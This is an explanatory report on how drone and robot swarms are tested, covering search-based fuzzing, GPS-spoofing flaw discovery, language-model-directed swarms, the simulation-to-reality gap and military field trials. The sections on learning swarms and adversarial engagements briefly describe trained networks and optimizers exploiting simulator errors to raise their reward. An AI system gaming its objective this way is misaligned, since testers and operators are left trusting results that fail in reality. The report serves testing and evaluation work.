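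A computer picked 1,000 combinations spread evenly over these ranges. The team ran each one 10 times, with 300 of the survivors in new random places each time. The map came from a satellite photograph of Kobe taken hours after the 1995 earthquake. The team then trained a small neural network on the results from 750 of the combinations, used 150 to tune it, and held back 100 to test it. The network predicts the search time for any combination almost instantly, so analysts can explore settings that nobody simulated.

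In the last phase, the team drew lessons from the network. Larger swarms were always faster, up to the maximum of 50 drones. Radio range beyond about 350 meters added little. The best mix of roles depended on the other factors. With 10 drones and the shortest range, a swarm of only social searchers was fastest, while 50 drones with the same range did best with some relays. The best mix also changed during the mission. Spreading out helped find the first survivors, but in most cases anti-social searchers were of little use after that.

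The Army team's result on swarm size doesn't contradict Bjerknes and Winfield's finding that larger swarms can be less reliable. The team didn't include broken drones as a factor, so the experiment couldn't have shown any harm from them.

The team found the most serious flaw by watching replays. When they plotted every drone's position minute by minute, they saw that all the drones returned to recharge at the same time, which could leave the city unsearched. Each drone was following a sensible rule about its own battery. The average search times did not reveal the problem, probably because every configuration had the flaw, so it made none of them look worse than the others. Jablonski and colleagues suggest staggering the launches or using several launch sites.

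Testers can also use the neural network's errors to decide where to look for failures. On one of the 100 combinations held back for testing, the simulation took much longer toward the end of the mission than the network predicted. Testers could start with those runs, since the general trend doesn't explain what happened in them.

### Searching for a failure

Evenly spread runs are good for estimating average effects, but a rare failure can easily fall between them. Random sampling has a similar problem. If a flaw shows up in one random scenario out of 10,000, a tester who runs 10,000 of them still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next one:

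1. Define a distance to failure. If drones must stay at least 2 meters from obstacles and the closest approach during a mission was 6 meters, the distance to failure is 4.
2. Change the scenario slightly, for example by moving an obstacle or adding another aircraft nearby, and run the mission again.
3. If the distance shrank, keep the change. If it grew, undo the change and try another.
4. Continue from the best scenario so far until the distance falls below zero or time runs out.

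In 2017, when there was very little work on testing robot swarms, Wei, Timmis and Alexander at the University of York proposed a search-based method for doing so. A purely random test would count runs with closest approaches of 6, 5 and 3 meters simply as passes, while a search-based test treats them as progress toward finding a failure.

Choosing the distance is harder for a swarm than for a single aircraft, because a swarm can maintain all its clearances and still leave half the area unsearched. In *System-Level Test Case Generation and Execution for Distributed Cooperative Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024), Marson, Deldar and Pretschner of the Technical University of Munich extended a search method that engineers already use for self-driving cars and single drones. They added the group's overall task and information about its individual members to the search. When they applied the method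 to a model of a decentralized swarm, it produced scenarios that threatened both the swarm's safety and its task.

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2024) combines five requirements into one score: distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing between neighbors, and progress toward the goal. The name refers to "fuzzing", the software security practice of feeding a program many altered inputs until something breaks. RSFuzz disturbs the swarm by flying another drone near it without contact, and focuses on the swarm members with the most influence over their neighbors.

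Three of the five scoring formulas printed in the RSFuzz paper are reversed. The spacing formula, for instance, takes the larger of two margins where it should take the smaller, so it scores well-spaced drones worse than touching ones, and a search that followed it would steer toward perfect spacing. RSFuzz did find failures, so its code presumably differs from the printed formulas, but a tester who copied them from the paper could run thousands of missions, find nothing and conclude that the swarm was safe.

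### What the searches found

*SwarmFlawFinder* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022), the main predecessor of RSFuzz, tested four published swarm programs for 24 hours each, using 4 to 15 drones. It counted a mission as failed if a drone in the swarm crashed into an object or another member, or if the mission took more than about twice its usual time. The search found 42 flaws, and the programs' developers acknowledged all of them.

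Jung's team reran the mission with small changes and compared the results to measure how much each drone's movement depended on each of the other drones and on outside objects. The search then favored scenarios that produced reactions not found in earlier runs. The team used this measure instead of tracking which lines of code the tests had run, a common practice in ordinary software testing, because a few flights run nearly all of a swarm's code and the differences in behavior come from the values the code processes.

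The flaws include these kinds:

- Badly balanced rules. The pull toward the group grew with distance until it outweighed obstacle avoidance, and a drone that had fallen behind flew into a wall.
- A group measure that hides stragglers. One program located the swarm by its average position, so it did not notice drones that were far behind, and the swarm eventually got stuck.
- Waiting for lost drones. One program assigned tasks to drones that had already crashed, then waited indefinitely for them to finish.
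- Avoidance that causes collisions. Drones swerved away from an outside object into each other, or took a detour without checking that it was clear.
- No incentive to stay. Drones that had run out of tasks drifted off the map.

The search used hostile drones to expose these flaws, but some of them can occur without an attack. A single crash is enough to trigger the endless wait, and an expendable swarm will lose drones on almost every mission.

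Repairing the flaws created new problems. The fix for the drone that flew into a wall often left the whole swarm stuck, so it needed a second fix. When Jung and colleagues applied all their fixes to one program together, two conflicted and the flaws they were meant to correct came back, so the team had to retune both by hand. Each fix had worked when tested alone, so testers need to repeat the full search after every change.

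Zhou and colleagues calculate that the causal measurements require 26,600 extra runs per test case for a mission with 15 drones, four outside influences and 1,400 time steps. On three swarm programs, RSFuzz was, on average, 17.75% more effective and 38.4% more efficient than earlier tools. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a thesis from the University of Virginia, applies the same causal measure to wrongly set parameters. The debugging tool Swarmbug takes this approach, tracing bad swarm behavior to a faulty setting and proposing a better one.

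SwarmFuzz, from 2023, looks for flaws that let an error in one drone's estimate of its own position cause a different drone to crash. In *Framework for discovering GPS spoofing attacks in drone swarms*, Yao found that directed search exposed such flaws several times as often as random search, and that larger swarms were more vulnerable.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao and Dash, 2026) describes two versions of its search tool. One had an average success rate of 48.8% on a popular swarm program but found no attacks in swarms whose members were connected differently. The other did about as well on the popular program and also found attacks in the other swarms. A tester who had only the first version could have taken the lack of results as a sign that those other swarms resisted spoofing. Testers can guard against this mistake by planting a known flaw in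 the swarm and checking that the search finds it.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports five design flaws in two well-known collision avoidance methods. A single false message could push robots off course or make them collide. The team tested this in a simple simulator, in a more realistic one, and on small real drones.

### Swarms that learn, and swarms that take orders from a language model

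In reinforcement learning, a neural network practices a task in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. The designers write the reward, and training produces the behavior. Training involves random numbers, so repeating it with the same settings gives a different network, which may react differently in unusual situations. Retraining therefore makes earlier test results out of date, just as a software update does. The network can also learn to exploit any simulator error that raises its reward. If testers use the same simulator, the error will still be there and the behavior will pass the test.

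A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so testers can replay a failure. Language models typically choose their words partly at random, so they can give different orders for the same input. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation matters. In their system, a user describes a mission in plain language, and a language model directs ten simulated drones by sending commands and reading their status until the mission is over. Because one model makes all the decisions, this is more a centrally planned fleet than a swarm in the strict sense.

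The team ran every mission ten times with each of six models. The starting conditions were identical and the simulated weather was calm, so all the variation came from the language model. These are the numbers of successful runs out of ten for four of the models:

| Mission | GPT 5.2 | GLM 4.7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 2 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
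| Cover an area, without the tool | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Form a star | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

The two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, did worse overall. The results in the second row look better than they are, because a run without the planning tool counted as a success if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and nothing collided. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off its motors. GPT 5.2 often got the drones into position but failed to finish the landing.

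The causes of failure varied from model to model. In the irrigation mission, GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it was needed. In the star formation, which the team designed to make drones cross paths, there were three collisions in GPT's runs and two in GLM's.

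Newer models have since overtaken these six, so the scores are out of date, but repeated runs are still necessary. GPT 5.2 formed a star in six of ten runs. At that rate, a single demonstration would have had a 60% chance of succeeding, and the audience would have learned very little about the next flight. Even ten runs are few, since six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

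One way to reduce the variation is to have the language model write a program before the flight, which engineers can then freeze and test like other software. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tested this on five types of drone mission, with ten runs of each. When the model wrote each program in one attempt, 34% of the runs succeeded. Adding automatic checks of the code and of a simulated flight, with up to three rewrites, raised the success rate to 88%. The code checks alone reached only 44% and the flight checks alone 56%, because each caught errors that the other missed.

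By default, the same model wrote the programs and did much of the checking, so it may have missed some mistakes for the same reason it made them. Astu and colleagues limit their approval to the mission and environment tested and still want a person to supervise real flights.

### Dead drones that keep fighting

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer et al., 2026) simulates a group of drones defending a valuable target against an attacking swarm. The attackers steer away from nearby defenders, so the defenders can herd them as well as shoot at them. An optimizer plans the defenders' flight paths to maximize the target's chance of survival.

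Tracking every possible set of survivors would take too long, so models of this kind often give each drone a survival probability that falls as the battle goes on. In the simplest version, this probability does not affect how the attackers steer, so a defender with a 1% chance of still being in the air repels them as strongly as an undamaged one. The optimizer exploited this by turning attackers away with defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed, which the team calls "ghost herding".

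Walton and colleagues tried two corrections. One reduces a defender's influence in proportion to its survival probability, and the other removes it once that probability drops to 50%. They then calculated how many defenders it would take to stop 50 attackers:

| Influence of a destroyed defender | Attackers have 10% longer weapon range | Defenders have 10% longer weapon range |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at full strength | 21 | 21 |
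| Fades with survival probability | 52 | 37 |
| Stops at 50% survival probability | 65 | 30 |

A planner who used the uncorrected model would have bought fewer than half the defenders needed under either corrected model against the longer-ranged attackers. The repeated 21 is a warning sign, because the side with the longer range should have an advantage. Testers can check any simulator this way by changing an input that must matter and seeing whether the result changes. The two corrected models also give different results, and neither consistently gives the more conservative estimate.

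To decide which models to trust, the team simulated 200 random battles in which destroyed drones were removed. Both corrected models came close to the average result, while the uncorrected one predicted that the target would survive even in battles where it was destroyed. The random battles used the same assumptions about movement and weapons as the models. Walton and colleagues say the comparison validates how the model handles random losses, but not any particular aircraft, sensor, radio or weapon. They also say that the numbers of defenders are not force requirements for a real battle, and that someone would first have to calibrate the model with experimental data.

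Flying real drones would not settle everything either. If a computer declared drones "destroyed" at random during a flight test, the losses would still come from the same assumed formula. And the team's largest battle had 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders, far too many for a flight test.

### Rankings, rates and leads

Simulations are more reliable for comparing swarms than for predicting how well a single swarm will perform. If a simulator makes every camera slightly too good, both swarms benefit, and the better one will probably still score higher. The comparison is less reliable when the error favors one design. A simulator with perfect radios overrates a swarm that needs constant messages more than one that needs few, and could rank them in the wrong order.

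Failure rates are much harder to get from a simulation, even a realistic one. A rate depends on how often each situation comes up in actual use, and neither a designed experiment nor a search is meant to reproduce that. Gulosh's design spread the settings evenly over their ranges, whether or not they were equally likely in combat. Search tools pick scenarios because they cause failures, so a 48.8% success rate in finding flaws doesn't mean that the swarm would fail on half its missions. A simulated rate also leaves out any effect that nobody put into the model, no matter how many runs are added.

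A specific failure is more useful because the search records the exact scenario that produced it, and testers can try that scenario on real aircraft. Zhou and colleagues used palm-sized drones called Crazyflies to reproduce some of the flaws they had found. Some failures will turn out to be faults in the simulator, which are also worth finding before anyone relies on further runs.

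## From simulator to real aircraft

Engineers usually move from a simulation to an outdoor swarm in stages, replacing a few simulated parts with real ones each time. If the swarm starts to behave differently, they have only a few possible causes to check. Every stage still leaves out some real-world conditions, and those conditions can determine which of two designs works better.

### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

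A software-in-the-loop test runs the real flight software against a simulated aircraft. It exposes bugs that a simplified research program would not contain, such as messages arriving out of order. Radios, positioning, airflow and batteries are still simulated. Processor timing usually is too, because the software runs on a fast desktop computer and the simulated clock can pause until a slow calculation finishes.

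Running the same code in simulation and in flight also makes the two easier to compare. Pita-Romero, Arias-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures*, used one software framework for both simulated drones and real palm-sized Crazyflies. Their results cover only steady flight, because they removed the data from takeoff, landing and moving into formation. Removing it is reasonable for measuring how well a formation holds, but takeoff and landing can be the hardest part for a large swarm.

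A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a drone's real electronics to a simulator. The drone's computer receives simulated sensor readings and sends motor commands back, so the test includes real processor timing. A bench test with the same cheap computer could have caught the timing fault in Phillips and colleagues' safety monitor before takeoff. Engineers can also connect real radios, which compete for the same channel, although radios on a bench don't move apart or turn their antennas away from each other.

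In indoor flights with motion tracking, cameras around a hall measure every drone's position, typically to within millimeters. These flights involve real motors, batteries and air, including downwash, the air that a quadcopter pushes down onto anything below it. Verdoucq and colleagues gave vertical distance extra weight in their flocking rules to protect drones that fly above one another. Positioning is still unrealistically accurate, and there is no wind.

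A mixed test flies a few real drones together with many virtual ones. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a system that treats both kinds identically, so one commander can direct a much larger swarm than the team could physically fly. But the real and virtual drones never obstructed each other, so a mixed flight can test the commander and the control software but not whether that many drones would fit in the same airspace.

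| Test | What becomes real | What stays simulated or too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Flight code | Processor timing, radios, positioning, airflow, batteries |
| Hardware in the loop | Processor timing, and radios if connected | Positioning, airflow, batteries |
| Indoor flight with motion tracking | Motors, downwash, battery variation | Positioning, wind, radio distances |
| Mixed real and virtual flight | The few real drones and the commander's workload | Everything physical about the virtual drones |

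### How a small error grows

Every robot has a reality gap, the difference between how it behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the field. In a swarm, each drone's neighbors also react to its errors and pass on the effects.

A delay can keep the two drones that turn toward each other's heading from settling on a shared one. Without a delay, if each turns by half the difference (*w* = 0.5), a gap of 40 degrees closes in one step. If the measurement has to travel to a ground station and back, each drone may act on a difference that is one step old. At the first step, both turn 20 degrees and the gap closes. At the second step, they still act on the old difference of 40 degrees, so each turns another 20 and they end up 40 degrees apart in the opposite direction. The gap then runs 40, 0, −40, −40, 0, 40, 40 and so on forever.

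In a simulator without the delay, *w* = 0.5 would look like the best setting. At *w* = 0.1, the delay does no harm and the gap shrinks steadily. If a drone were flying alone to a fixed heading, the delay would only make it start its turn one step late, which a tester could easily dismiss.

Contact between robots can have a similar effect. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* compares several ways of evolving control software for wheeled robots. In simulation, the robots slipped past each other and along the walls. The real robots got stuck more easily, so they clustered, mostly against the walls. The study attributes this to friction, which the simulator probably did not model accurately enough. The few differences between the methods in simulation disappeared on the real robots.

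Differences between simulation and reality can also improve performance. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a built-in protection system that the simulator lacked. It made them slow down and turn away, or stop farther apart than they did in simulation. This is apparently why they did better in reality on one mission, which involved controlling their speed.

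### When the better design loses

Researchers at the Université libre de Bruxelles have spent years measuring how often simulations rank two designs in the wrong order. They usually use swarms of 20 e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. Most of the robots' programs come from automatic design methods, which test thousands of candidates in simulation and keep the best.

The EvoStick method evolves a small neural network by adjusting 50 numbers, and the network can produce almost any reaction to the sensors. The Chocolate method instead assembles a program from twelve ready-made modules, such as "stop" or "move toward the light", and tunes their settings. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) introduced Chocolate in a study with 350 runs on real robots, in which the method outperformed human designers on a set of five tasks.

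*Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020) compared EvoStick, Chocolate and Maple, a newer method that uses Chocolate's modules in a different structure. Each method produced ten programs per task, and the team ran each program once in simulation and once on 20 real robots. In one task, the robots had two minutes to gather on one of two black spots. EvoStick performed significantly better than the other two methods in simulation but significantly worse on the real robots. Ligot and colleagues call this a rank inversion and report that the earlier experiments by Francesca's team also produced one.

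The robots' movements suggest what went wrong. In simulation, EvoStick's robots followed the edge of the arena and then turned toward others that had already found a spot. The real robots tended to stay near the edge, and those that found a spot soon left it. In a second task, carrying imaginary items from two sources to a nest, EvoStick's simulated robots drove in circles that passed through both a source and the nest. On the real robots, a modest change in turning made the circles much smaller, so the swarm clustered near the light that marked the nest and collected little.

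*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) measured how much performance dropped from simulation to real robots on two similar tasks. Chocolate's programs lost 29% of their simulated score, and EvoStick's lost 81%. At those rates, an EvoStick program would have to score about 3.7 times as high as a Chocolate program in simulation to match it on real robots.

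To check whether an inaccurate simulator explained the drops, Ligot and Birattari repeated the design process on a second simulator that had predicted real results better. The drops were about the same, at 25% for Chocolate and 86% for EvoStick. They conclude that a flexible method such as EvoStick overfits, exploiting details of whichever simulator it trains in. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018), they had already produced a rank inversion without real robots, by designing programs in one simulator and testing them in another.

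The 2022 study also pooled 1,021 programs from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions, and compared them in 43,520 pairs. The simulator used for the design correctly predicted which program did better on real robots in 47% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. The second simulator was right in 54%. Even a perfect simulator would have gotten some pairs wrong, because most of the programs ran only once on real robots and luck decided some of the results.

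The type of program mattered more than the simulator. For evolved neural networks, the design simulator's prediction was typically off by about five times the real score. The typical error was about 28% for hand-written programs and about 32% for those built from modules. These tests used wheeled robots on a flat floor, so the exact numbers are a poor guide for drones. But the cause, a design process that exploits simulator errors, applies just as much to a drone swarm that learned to fly in simulation. Hand-written flocking rules are probably less exposed, although an engineer who spends months tuning them in one simulator is also fitting them to its errors, only more slowly.

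### Drones waiting for a clear path

Brown and Adams studied a far larger swarm built for military use. A team called CCAST developed it for OFFSET, a DARPA program that aimed to have up to 250 vehicles operate in a mock town. The team's fleet for the final exercise had 183 vehicles, 139 of them multirotor drones and 44 ground robots, which cost from about $750 to $3,900 each.

DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. A central program assigned tasks to the nearest suitable drones, and each drone planned its own route. A drone that found no clear route hovered, using battery power, and then tried again. Brown and Adams count this as a block. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 meters, while the software required only 2 meters between drones. Even at that spacing, the launch area planned for Fort Campbell could hold only 206 of the 240 vehicles the team wanted to deploy.

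Before the exercise, Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulations, half of them for another mock town that DARPA had first chosen. In each, 60 drones inspected 12 buildings. The runs varied the spacing in the launch area from 2 to 5 meters and split the launch into between one and six waves, 90 seconds apart. For Fort Campbell, they also compared a square grid of drones with a hexagonal one. The simulations led to these predictions:

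- Most blocks would happen in or near the launch area, first at takeoff and again when drones came back with low batteries.
- Wider spacing would reduce the total time that drones spent blocked, with little benefit beyond 4 meters.
- Two or three waves would usually help, but more could make things worse. The best number depended on which buildings the drones had to inspect.
- A hexagonal grid would save space but cause more congestion.

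The number of blocks turned out to be a misleading measure of how well a spacing worked. At Fort Campbell, the 2-meter spacing produced the fewest blocks because drones stuck over the launch area never got far enough to meet new obstacles, but it also produced some of the longest delays.

The exercise did not test these predictions directly because the team had simulated a compact launch area of 37 by 41 meters, mostly a parking lot. The real one had almost the same total area but was split into three separate strips, the longest 6 meters wide and 142 meters long. After the event, Brown and Adams therefore made a second comparison, running the mission plan and starting positions from one shift, on November 16, through the simulator 20 times. On that day 91 vehicles were ready and 74 took part, many of them more than once. Other shifts were unsuitable because of high winds, small deployments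 or data mixed with another team's.

The following comparison covers the first hour, with the standard deviation between simulation runs in parentheses:

| Measure | Exercise | Simulation average |
|---|---|---|
| New blocks at the start of the mission | 31 | 38 (9.4) |
| Blocks of up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 (23.6) |
| Blocks of 30 to 60 seconds | 46 | 17 (3.2) |

The simulation and the exercise agree well in the first two rows. In the third, the exercise had almost three times as many blocks as the simulation, a difference of about nine standard deviations. Brown and Adams describe the durations as very similar and report a correlation of 0.996 between the two sets. But that correlation is across 21 categories of duration, and nearly all the blocks fall into the shortest, so it would be almost perfect even if the counts for longer durations differed. With only the counts above and zeros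 in the other categories, the correlation would still be 0.99.

The correlation for when blocks occurred was 0.82, which is more informative because blocks came in several bursts during the hour. The correlation for the number of orders sent to the drones was only 0.56. The human commander had sent many extra orders during the exercise, some of them to free stuck drones by changing their altitude slightly, and Brown and Adams left these extra orders out of the simulation.

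The simulator also did not model an enemy. In the exercise, simulated weapons "neutralized" drones near one heavily defended building, so they went home and no blocks occurred there. In the simulation, that building was one of the places where drones got stuck. The simulator gave every drone the same flight characteristics and assumed that battery charge falls at a steady rate.

Brown and Adams conclude that the match supports using the simulator to plan launches. The match does support using the simulator to estimate roughly how many short blocks a plan will cause, and when. The case for choosing 4-meter spacing over 2-meter spacing is weaker, because nobody flew the same mission at both spacings. The e-puck experiments are a reason to make that comparison with real drones, since a simulator can match one design fairly well and still rank two designs wrongly.

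### Ten drones near Bordeaux

In their flocking experiments, Verdoucq and colleagues compared several settings in the field. Outdoors, the swarm changed from a loose cloud to an aligned school at about twice the alignment weight needed in simulation. The two differed even though the simulator ran the same control software as the real swarm and the team had fitted its flight model to recorded flights.

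That flight model has one fitted number, a response time of 1.12 seconds. When a simulated drone receives a new target position, it covers about 36% of the distance in the half second before the next command. The team fitted the number to flights in which a drone flew a series of straight lines. Drones in a flock turn constantly as they react to each other, so the number was fitted to easier flying than the simulator had to predict. The simulator also left out wind, radio delay and transmission errors. On the two days of flying in April 2025, the wind was 18 to 22 kilometers per hour, with gusts of up to 33.

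The outdoor trial was easier than a military mission would be. Corrections from a ground station gave the drones a position accuracy of about 10 centimeters, compared with errors of up to 5 meters in the CCAST swarm. The drones did not send each other messages. Each had its own control program, which received positions from a ground station and sent commands back through it. The trial therefore tested the flocking rules in real flight, but not the radio links that a swarm without a ground station would need.

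To test how the flock reacted to a threat, the team sent an eleventh drone straight at its center. The swarm split into two groups at different heights and came back together about 5 seconds after the intruder left. In one closely studied run, just above the transition, the drones were flying in the same direction again within 5 to 6 seconds. The intruder also disturbed the flock's alignment in simulation, but more strongly and over a wider range of weights than in the field.

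Verdoucq and colleagues argue that a swarm responds best to threats when it is near the transition, where small disturbances spread quickly. The evidence that such a swarm also recovers faster than an aligned school comes from simulation, with 200 runs per condition. There were too few outdoor flights to rank the two. A designer who used the simulator's transition weight outdoors would get a loose cloud instead of a flock near the transition.

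Up to a weight of 0.3, the drones spread out about as far outdoors as in simulation. The smallest distance between any two drones, which matters most for collisions, was also in roughly the same range, but the outdoor data were too noisy to show whether it followed the simulated trend.

### Narrowing the gap

Better calibration is the most obvious remedy, and the Bordeaux results suggest starting with recordings of drones flying as a group. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) follows a cycle for robots that cost about $80 each: measure the real robots, put the measurements into the simulator, run the experiments there, then test on the robots and correct any mismatches. Testers need to keep some recorded flights out of this cycle so they can check whether the simulator predicts flights it was not adjusted to match.

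Calibration is also specific to one model of drone. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) argues that moving control software from one type of robot to another creates problems like those of the reality gap. If the maker of an expendable drone switches to a cheaper motor, the existing calibration may not fit the next drones delivered.

More detailed simulators are unlikely to solve the problem, according to the review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, partly because simulating thousands of robots in high detail would need too much computing power.

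Another remedy for an inaccurate simulator is to vary its settings at random. A program that works under many different settings is more likely to work in reality. Ligot and Birattari tested this on their 1,021 programs. With the original simulator, the typical prediction missed the real score by 100%. Taking the median result from 50 randomly varied simulators cut this error to about 54%. The improvement in choosing the better of two programs was much smaller, from 47% correct to about 53%, and using 500 simulators was slightly worse than using 30 or 50.

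Varying the simulator is more useful as a warning. If a program's score drops sharply when the simulated sensors become slightly noisier, the program is probably relying on something that does not exist in reality. When two programs were designed in different ways, such as an evolved network and a program written by a person, the second simulator identified the better one in 67% of pairs, compared with 51% for the original. When both programs were of the same kind, no simulator did better than chance.

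*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes making the simulated robots worse than the real ones and their surroundings harsher. If the swarm still succeeds, the real robots should have an easier time. This is a sensible way to add a safety margin for properties such as battery life, but it is less dependable for interactions between robots, because making each robot worse does not always make the swarm worse. In the two-drone example, drones that turn slowly toward each other tolerate a delay that makes more responsive drones swing endlessly, so a simulator with slow-turning drones would have hidden the problem. Testers therefore need to vary properties like responsiveness in both directions.

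### From ten drones to a hundred

Most real tests use far fewer drones than a military swarm would. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could collide or disturb each other, while a hundred form 4,950. The drones in a swarm may also share one radio channel, and a shared channel already lost many messages in the eight-drone flights by Phillips and colleagues.

In the Bordeaux simulations, twice as many drones needed about twice the alignment weight. If this proportion held, 100 drones would need ten times the weight that ten drones need. In the field, ten drones made the transition at a weight between 0.1 and 0.2, so 100 would need a weight between 1 and 2. The team never went above 0.4, because stronger interactions tended to push the commands to their limits and could make the drones oscillate. By this estimate, 100 drones could not form a stable school with these rules.

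That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Two swarm sizes can't show whether the relationship is linear or levels off, and the outdoor flights used only one size. But the opposite assumption, that a hundred drones will behave like ten, conflicts with the study's only evidence on size. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots first helped the group, then helped less, and finally made it worse because the robots got in each other's way. If testers stopped while performance was still rising, they would expect larger swarms to do better when they would actually do worse.

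The same score can also mean different things in swarms of different sizes. Verdoucq's team scored alignment from 0 to 1, where 1 means all drones fly in the same direction. Ten drones with random headings score about 0.28 on average because a few headings happen to agree. By the same formula, a hundred would score about 0.09. A score of 0.28 therefore indicates disorder in the small swarm but a weak common direction in the large one.

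A simulator that matches real flights of ten drones is likely to be accurate at that size, but the match is weak evidence about a swarm of a hundred. Testers can strengthen the evidence by flying swarms of several sizes, such as 10, 20 and 40, and recording the simulator's prediction before each flight. If the predictions hold at all of these sizes, a claim about 50 drones becomes reasonable. A claim about a hundred still assumes that no new problem, such as a full radio channel or a crowded launch area, appears before the swarm reaches that size.

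Mixed tests can check some of this at low cost. For example, ten real drones could fly among 90 virtual ones. The real drones would have to treat the virtual ones as neighbors and steer around them, which the CCAST drones did not do. Real transmitters on the ground could send the virtual drones' messages, so that the radio channel carries the full load. The virtual drones would still produce no downwash, and collisions with them would cause no damage.

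## Field trials

Outdoor flights with more than a handful of drones are rare in published research. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on new ways to control swarms, verify them or manage their tasks, and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment. About three papers, or 1%, reported flying more than three drones outdoors. The survey covered five years of four engineering conferences, so it left out journals and most military trials, which are much larger. A few military teams have published detailed papers about their flights. For other trials, the main public record is a press release, which tends to give the number of drones but say little about what went wrong.

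### What a field test requires

*Scenario-Based Field Testing of Drone Missions* (Vierhauser, Meixner and Biffl, 2024) describes small drone tests that need four to six people, depending on the number of drones. A mission commander runs the mission, a safety inspector keeps people out of the flight area, and a backup pilot stands by to take over. In one scenario, three drones take off together, each with its own pilot. Assigning a backup pilot to every drone is impractical for a swarm of fifty, so large trials rely on keeping the aircraft apart and on limits built into the software.

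In August 2015, the Naval Postgraduate School flew fifty aircraft in two separate stacks of 25. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes foam aircraft with a wingspan of 1.45 meters, built mostly from hobby parts to a target of $1,000 each. Within a stack, each aircraft had its own altitude slot, 15 meters from the next, partly because satellite navigation measures altitude imprecisely. An electronic fence in the autopilot was meant to contain any aircraft that strayed. The slots made a collision unlikely even if the swarm software failed, so the flight couldn't show whether that software would keep aircraft apart at a single altitude.

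Preparing the aircraft took far longer than flying them. At 20 minutes per aircraft, one crew would have needed more than 22 hours to check 67 of them. The team cut the checks to less than ten minutes each, ran three stations in parallel and set aside nearly four hours. It prepared 68 aircraft to fly 50 because it had learned to expect three usable aircraft out of every four. Chung and colleagues credit these checks with the fact that only one aircraft had a problem in the air. They are probably right, but a soldier is unlikely to spend ten minutes checking each expendable drone, so more of them would probably fail in use than in the trial.

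Battery life limited how long the whole swarm could fly together. Each aircraft could fly for about 50 minutes, but launching all fifty took just over 28, an average of one every 33.5 seconds. All fifty were in the air for 9 minutes and 45 seconds before they had to start landing. At the same launch rate, the first aircraft would run out of power as the ninetieth took off, so a swarm of ninety could never have flown together. Short flights also miss problems that take time to develop. In a simulated search for earthquake survivors, the US Army's engineers found that every drone returned to recharge at once, a flaw that would not appear in ten minutes.

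Weather is another difficulty, because testers can't reproduce the same wind. Vierhauser and colleagues add that most field tests are improvised, and that testers often record the steps and results poorly or not at all. They propose a format borrowed from software development. For each step, testers write down what must be true before it starts, what they will do, and what should happen as a result. This is a simple way to define failure before the flight. There is still little evidence that the format improves tests, since they tried it on three rescue scenarios and interviewed three drone developers.

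Finally, testers need a record of what happened that does not depend on the drones' own reports. If a swarm reports 40 targets, the testers have to know how many there were. For the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET program, a Navy team ran more than 8,000 meters of network cable through a mock town and put up 1,901 printed markers, which look like simple QR codes. The markers stood for people, bombs and other objects, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). Some had a small computer attached, so that a "bomb" could disable a robot that came too close. The markers gave the testers a reliable list to check against, but they also made the task easier, because a camera recognizes a printed pattern much more readily than it recognizes a person standing in a doorway.

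### Fifty aircraft in California

*ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (Hunsaker, 2015) reports that the Naval Postgraduate School team flew 50 aircraft together only five weeks after flying 30. The 50 aircraft flew in two groups of 25 and performed a basic task, following a leader in formation.

The aircraft chose their leader without an operator. Each one tracked the others through their radio messages and picked the highest aircraft in its group. This works only if all the aircraft have the same information, and Chung and colleagues write that the method "ideally" produces a single leader. An aircraft that missed the highest one's messages could pick a different leader, and the group would split even though every member had followed the rule.

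The team measured the radio links by logging how many position messages each aircraft received from the others. Every aircraft broadcast ten per second. On the ground, most received between six and ten per second from each of the others. Once the first 25 were flying, almost no messages got through between them and the aircraft still on the ground. When all fifty were flying, messages passed between the two stacks, but at a lower rate than within each stack. Aircraft in the air also received slightly fewer messages from each other than aircraft on the ground did, even though each radio increased its power tenfold after launch. A radio check on the runway would therefore have overestimated how well the network worked in flight.

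For part of the flight, the team also scored the formation of a group of 20 aircraft by the average distance between each follower's intended and actual positions. Testers need group measures like this, but the paper sets no limit for it, so the formation could neither pass nor fail. The launch did have a requirement, an average gap of 30 to 45 seconds between launches, which the team had worked out from the battery life. The result of 33.5 seconds met it.

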